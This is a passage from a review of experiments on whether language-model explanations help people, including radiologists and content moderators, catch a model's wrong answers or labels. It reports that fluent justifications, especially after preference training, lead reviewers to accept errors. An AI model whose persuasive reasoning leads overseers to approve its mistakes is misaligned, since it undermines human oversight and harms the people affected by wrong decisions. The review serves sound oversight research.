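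v = (R₁ + R₀ + W₁ + W₀) / 4

*R* is the raters' accuracy on right answers, and *W* is their accuracy on wrong ones. The subscript is 1 if the judgment without the reason was correct and 0 if it wasn't.

If a model is right 90 percent of the time and a rater accepts every label it gives, the rater's overall accuracy is also 90 percent. But both *R* terms are 1 and both *W* terms are 0, so balanced verifiability is 0.5, the same as for random guessing. Reasons that never change a rater's mind also score 0.5, because the rater stays right in two groups and wrong in the other two.

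Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without the model's justification and eight with it. Their accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which is too small to show that justifications do harm, but the study suggests that they offer little to students who can already check the answers themselves.

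For larger tests, the researchers used LLM raters, whose verdicts agreed moderately with the students' (Cohen's kappa about 0.5). The researchers followed two small models through training, including preference training, which teaches a model to write responses that people prefer. Some wrong answers were hard enough to spot that the raters accepted them when they saw no justification. On school arithmetic problems, justifications that Tulu 3.1 wrote before preference training let the raters catch 71.7 percent of these answers, compared with 60.2 percent for those it wrote afterward. The catch rate fell after preference training in six of the eight comparisons across both models and four sets of questions.

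Zhu and colleagues think that preference training makes all of a model's writing more fluent, so awkward wording no longer helps readers spot bad arguments. But Tulu's accuracy on the arithmetic problems also rose, from 66 to 82 percent. The mistakes that remained may have been on harder problems, where errors are difficult to spot however the model writes.

### Rewriting a reason so that its errors show

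The researchers then rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language had inconsistent effects, and all three lowered balanced verifiability on the arithmetic problems. Making the model sound less sure of its least confident answers worked no better than making it sound unsure of everything.

Two methods helped, and both added information that the original justification lacked. *Reflect-and-rephrase* compares a solution with other solutions to the same problem and rewrites it to point out doubtful steps. It raised balanced verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08 in mathematics but gave no consistent gain on factual questions, perhaps because a model that lacks the relevant fact can't identify the correct version.

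For those questions, *oracle-rephrase* splits the justification into separate claims and has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each one. The rewritten text has a visible note beside every claim the stronger model rejected or couldn't verify. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09.

These gains all come from LLM raters, and nobody has yet repeated the test with people. With oracle-rephrase, the raters may have simply followed the notes. A forum that could afford to have a stronger model check every reason might do better to have it check the labels instead.

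### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without help. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

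The group with step-by-step reasoning did best. Its accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without help and 7.2 points higher than that of the group given little more than a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures for how often the radiologists followed GPT-4 suggest something else:

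| Format of the advice | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed when only the diagnosis was right | Followed when the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

(For the list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis on it. The ranges cover wrong diagnoses with right and wrong explanations.)

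When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning followed it about as often as those who saw little more than the diagnosis. Those who saw the reasoning did better mainly because they accepted more of its correct diagnoses. They also received better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it didn't. On cases where the advice was equally good in every format, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage, though it still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice. The step-by-step format included only four wrong diagnoses, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well reasoning exposes errors.

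The third column matters most for right labels with wrong reasons. When radiologists saw faulty reasoning for a right diagnosis, they accepted the diagnosis 94 percent of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. They may have missed the faults, or noticed them and agreed with the diagnosis anyway. Either way, a reviewer's approval of a label is poor evidence that the reason for it is sound.

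### When an explanation can be checked

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of explanations helping people catch errors. Participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and were shown a model's answers, 60 percent of which were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5 percent. Those who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5 percent, which was better than the model. The group with explanations accepted more of the model's right answers (89.2 against 62.5 percent) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5 against 27.5 percent). However, each group had only 20 people, and even the group with explanations left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

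Explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people solved each puzzle, saw the model's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8 percent after the answer and 48.8 percent after the explanation, but their confidence rose. One likely difference is that a reader can compare a verbal argument with the wording of an LSAT question, while a description of shapes is harder to follow and check. That can't be the only difference, though, because explanations written by experts raised LSAT scores only to 55.5 percent.

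Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately used problems that people couldn't check. High school graduates, in five groups of 25, judged a model's answers to questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
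|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues write that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But by the measure in the last column, the full reasoning helped equally well, and every kind of explanation was better than none. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, though the difference from no explanation was only about seven judgments out of 96. Participants most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful, although it led them to accept the most wrong answers. Asking moderators whether they find explanations useful would therefore be a poor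 test of whether explanations help them catch wrong labels.

### One suggestion or several?

Stronger evidence for showing both sides comes from a task close to moderation. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, people who report illegal posts have to explain why the content is illegal. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, built a mock social media feed and asked people in Germany to report illegal posts under the right provision of German law. One group of 150 saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale. Another group of 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected.

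| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Chance could explain the small difference in the first row but not the large one in the second. If we take both differences as measured, a single suggestion gives better results overall only when the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time. The single suggestion was also quicker, with a median of 204 seconds per correct suggestion compared with 236 for the two-sided version.

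No group saw a suggestion without a rationale, so we can't tell how much harm the rationale did. Selecting a provision in advance may have been enough to steer people towards it. The two-sided arguments also had no reliable effect on the quality of the reasons people wrote in their own reports.

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) similarly found that GPT-3's explanations could lead people to misclassify roughly 20 percent of tweets, and that showing explanations for both verdicts could reduce the problem. But listing alternatives isn't enough, since the radiologists who received five possible diagnoses, with a reason for each but none against it, followed GPT-4's wrong first choice more often than anyone else.

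### Explanations or quotations?

In Elbakian and Carton's example, a false explanation treats a swear word in an invented comment about a barbecue restaurant as a personal attack. They expand the explanation into a chain of reasoning by adding that the rules forbid personal attacks and concluding that the comment must be removed. The added steps are valid, so the chain looks more careful, but it still contains this mistake. A moderator who hasn't seen the comment can discover the mistake only if the relevant sentence is quoted.

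Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared explanations with passages from the source. They asked 162 people to check facts that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, one had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to a search program, and one had a language model's explanation. The last two columns follow from the published rates of accuracy and acceptance:

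| Aid | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

People who read explanations and people who read passages didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but those who read passages caught twice as many errors. They also rejected more right answers, perhaps because the passages sometimes left out information they needed. People who read explanations were fast and accepted nearly every answer.

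The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Still, a classifier that explains its own label will normally argue for that label too.

Explanations seem to do less harm when the evidence is available beside them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everybody could open two evidence documents on the same screen. People used the wrong verdict 35.5 percent of the time without an explanation, 39.5 percent with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1 percent with an explanation of the system's uncertainty. These differences weren't significant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied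 Explanations* (2026) adds that participants often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations.

But explanations also made people less likely to read all the evidence. Participants opened all of it 83 percent of the time without an explanation and 55 to 57 percent of the time with one. The evidence probably also has to be on the screen for people to read it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provided links to sources instead, and according to Warren and colleagues, participants clicked on any of them only 22 to 28 percent of the time.

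Pointing to the source doesn't always make people more critical. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers in which highlights linked the model's reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights made them about 25 percent faster and better at recognising right answers, but also tended to make them believe that an answer was right. The model chose what to highlight, just as a classifier chooses what to quote. For Irons and colleagues, a search program picked the passages, so their result may overstate how much quotations help when a classifier selects them to defend its own label. As the review of the motorcycle jacket showed, such a quotation can be genuine and still leave out the evidence against the label.

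### Reviewing flagged comments

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 comments for removal and 800 of the flags are right. If moderators performed like the participants in the study of extracted facts, those who saw only explanations would uphold about 119 of the 200 wrong flags, leaving harmless comments deleted, and overturn 15 of the 800 right ones, leaving insults online. Those who saw only selected passages would uphold 39 wrong flags and overturn 127 right ones. Those who saw the full source would make the fewest mistakes in total, upholding 53 wrong flags and overturning 73 right ones. A different task would give different numbers, but the choice of aid affects which mistakes get through as well as how many.

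A moderator can usually read a whole forum comment in a few seconds, so it makes sense to show the comment and the rule first, with the quoted words marked in the comment, and the model's reason after them. For long documents, a moderator needs the quotation with its surrounding text and an easy way to open the rest. When a flag could fall under several rules, the study of illegal posts suggests showing the case for and against each rule instead of a single recommendation.

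A team can also have moderators decide before seeing the model's label. Zhu and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that such measures reduce over-reliance but don't make people better at telling good advice from bad. Moderators who trust the model less will also reject more of its correct labels.

Few of these experiments tested professional moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) did, and found that structured explanations made them faster, while generic, pre-written ones had no effect. Eighty percent of the moderators said they looked at generic explanations only when in doubt, and 12 percent said they ignored them. Speed is useful to a platform with millions of posts to review, but the participants who checked extracted facts were fastest with the aid that let the most errors through.

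The experiments also contained many more errors than a good classifier would make. In most of them, between 20 and 50 percent of the model's outputs were wrong, and participants often knew that their job was to find mistakes. A moderator whose classifier is wrong once in fifty flags may well stop looking for mistakes. A team can test this by mixing flags it knows to be right or wrong into the moderators' normal work and recording how many of each they uphold. The wrong flags should be real mistakes by the classifier, shown with the reasons it gave, because moderators would catch an absurd, made-up reason more easily than a plausible one.
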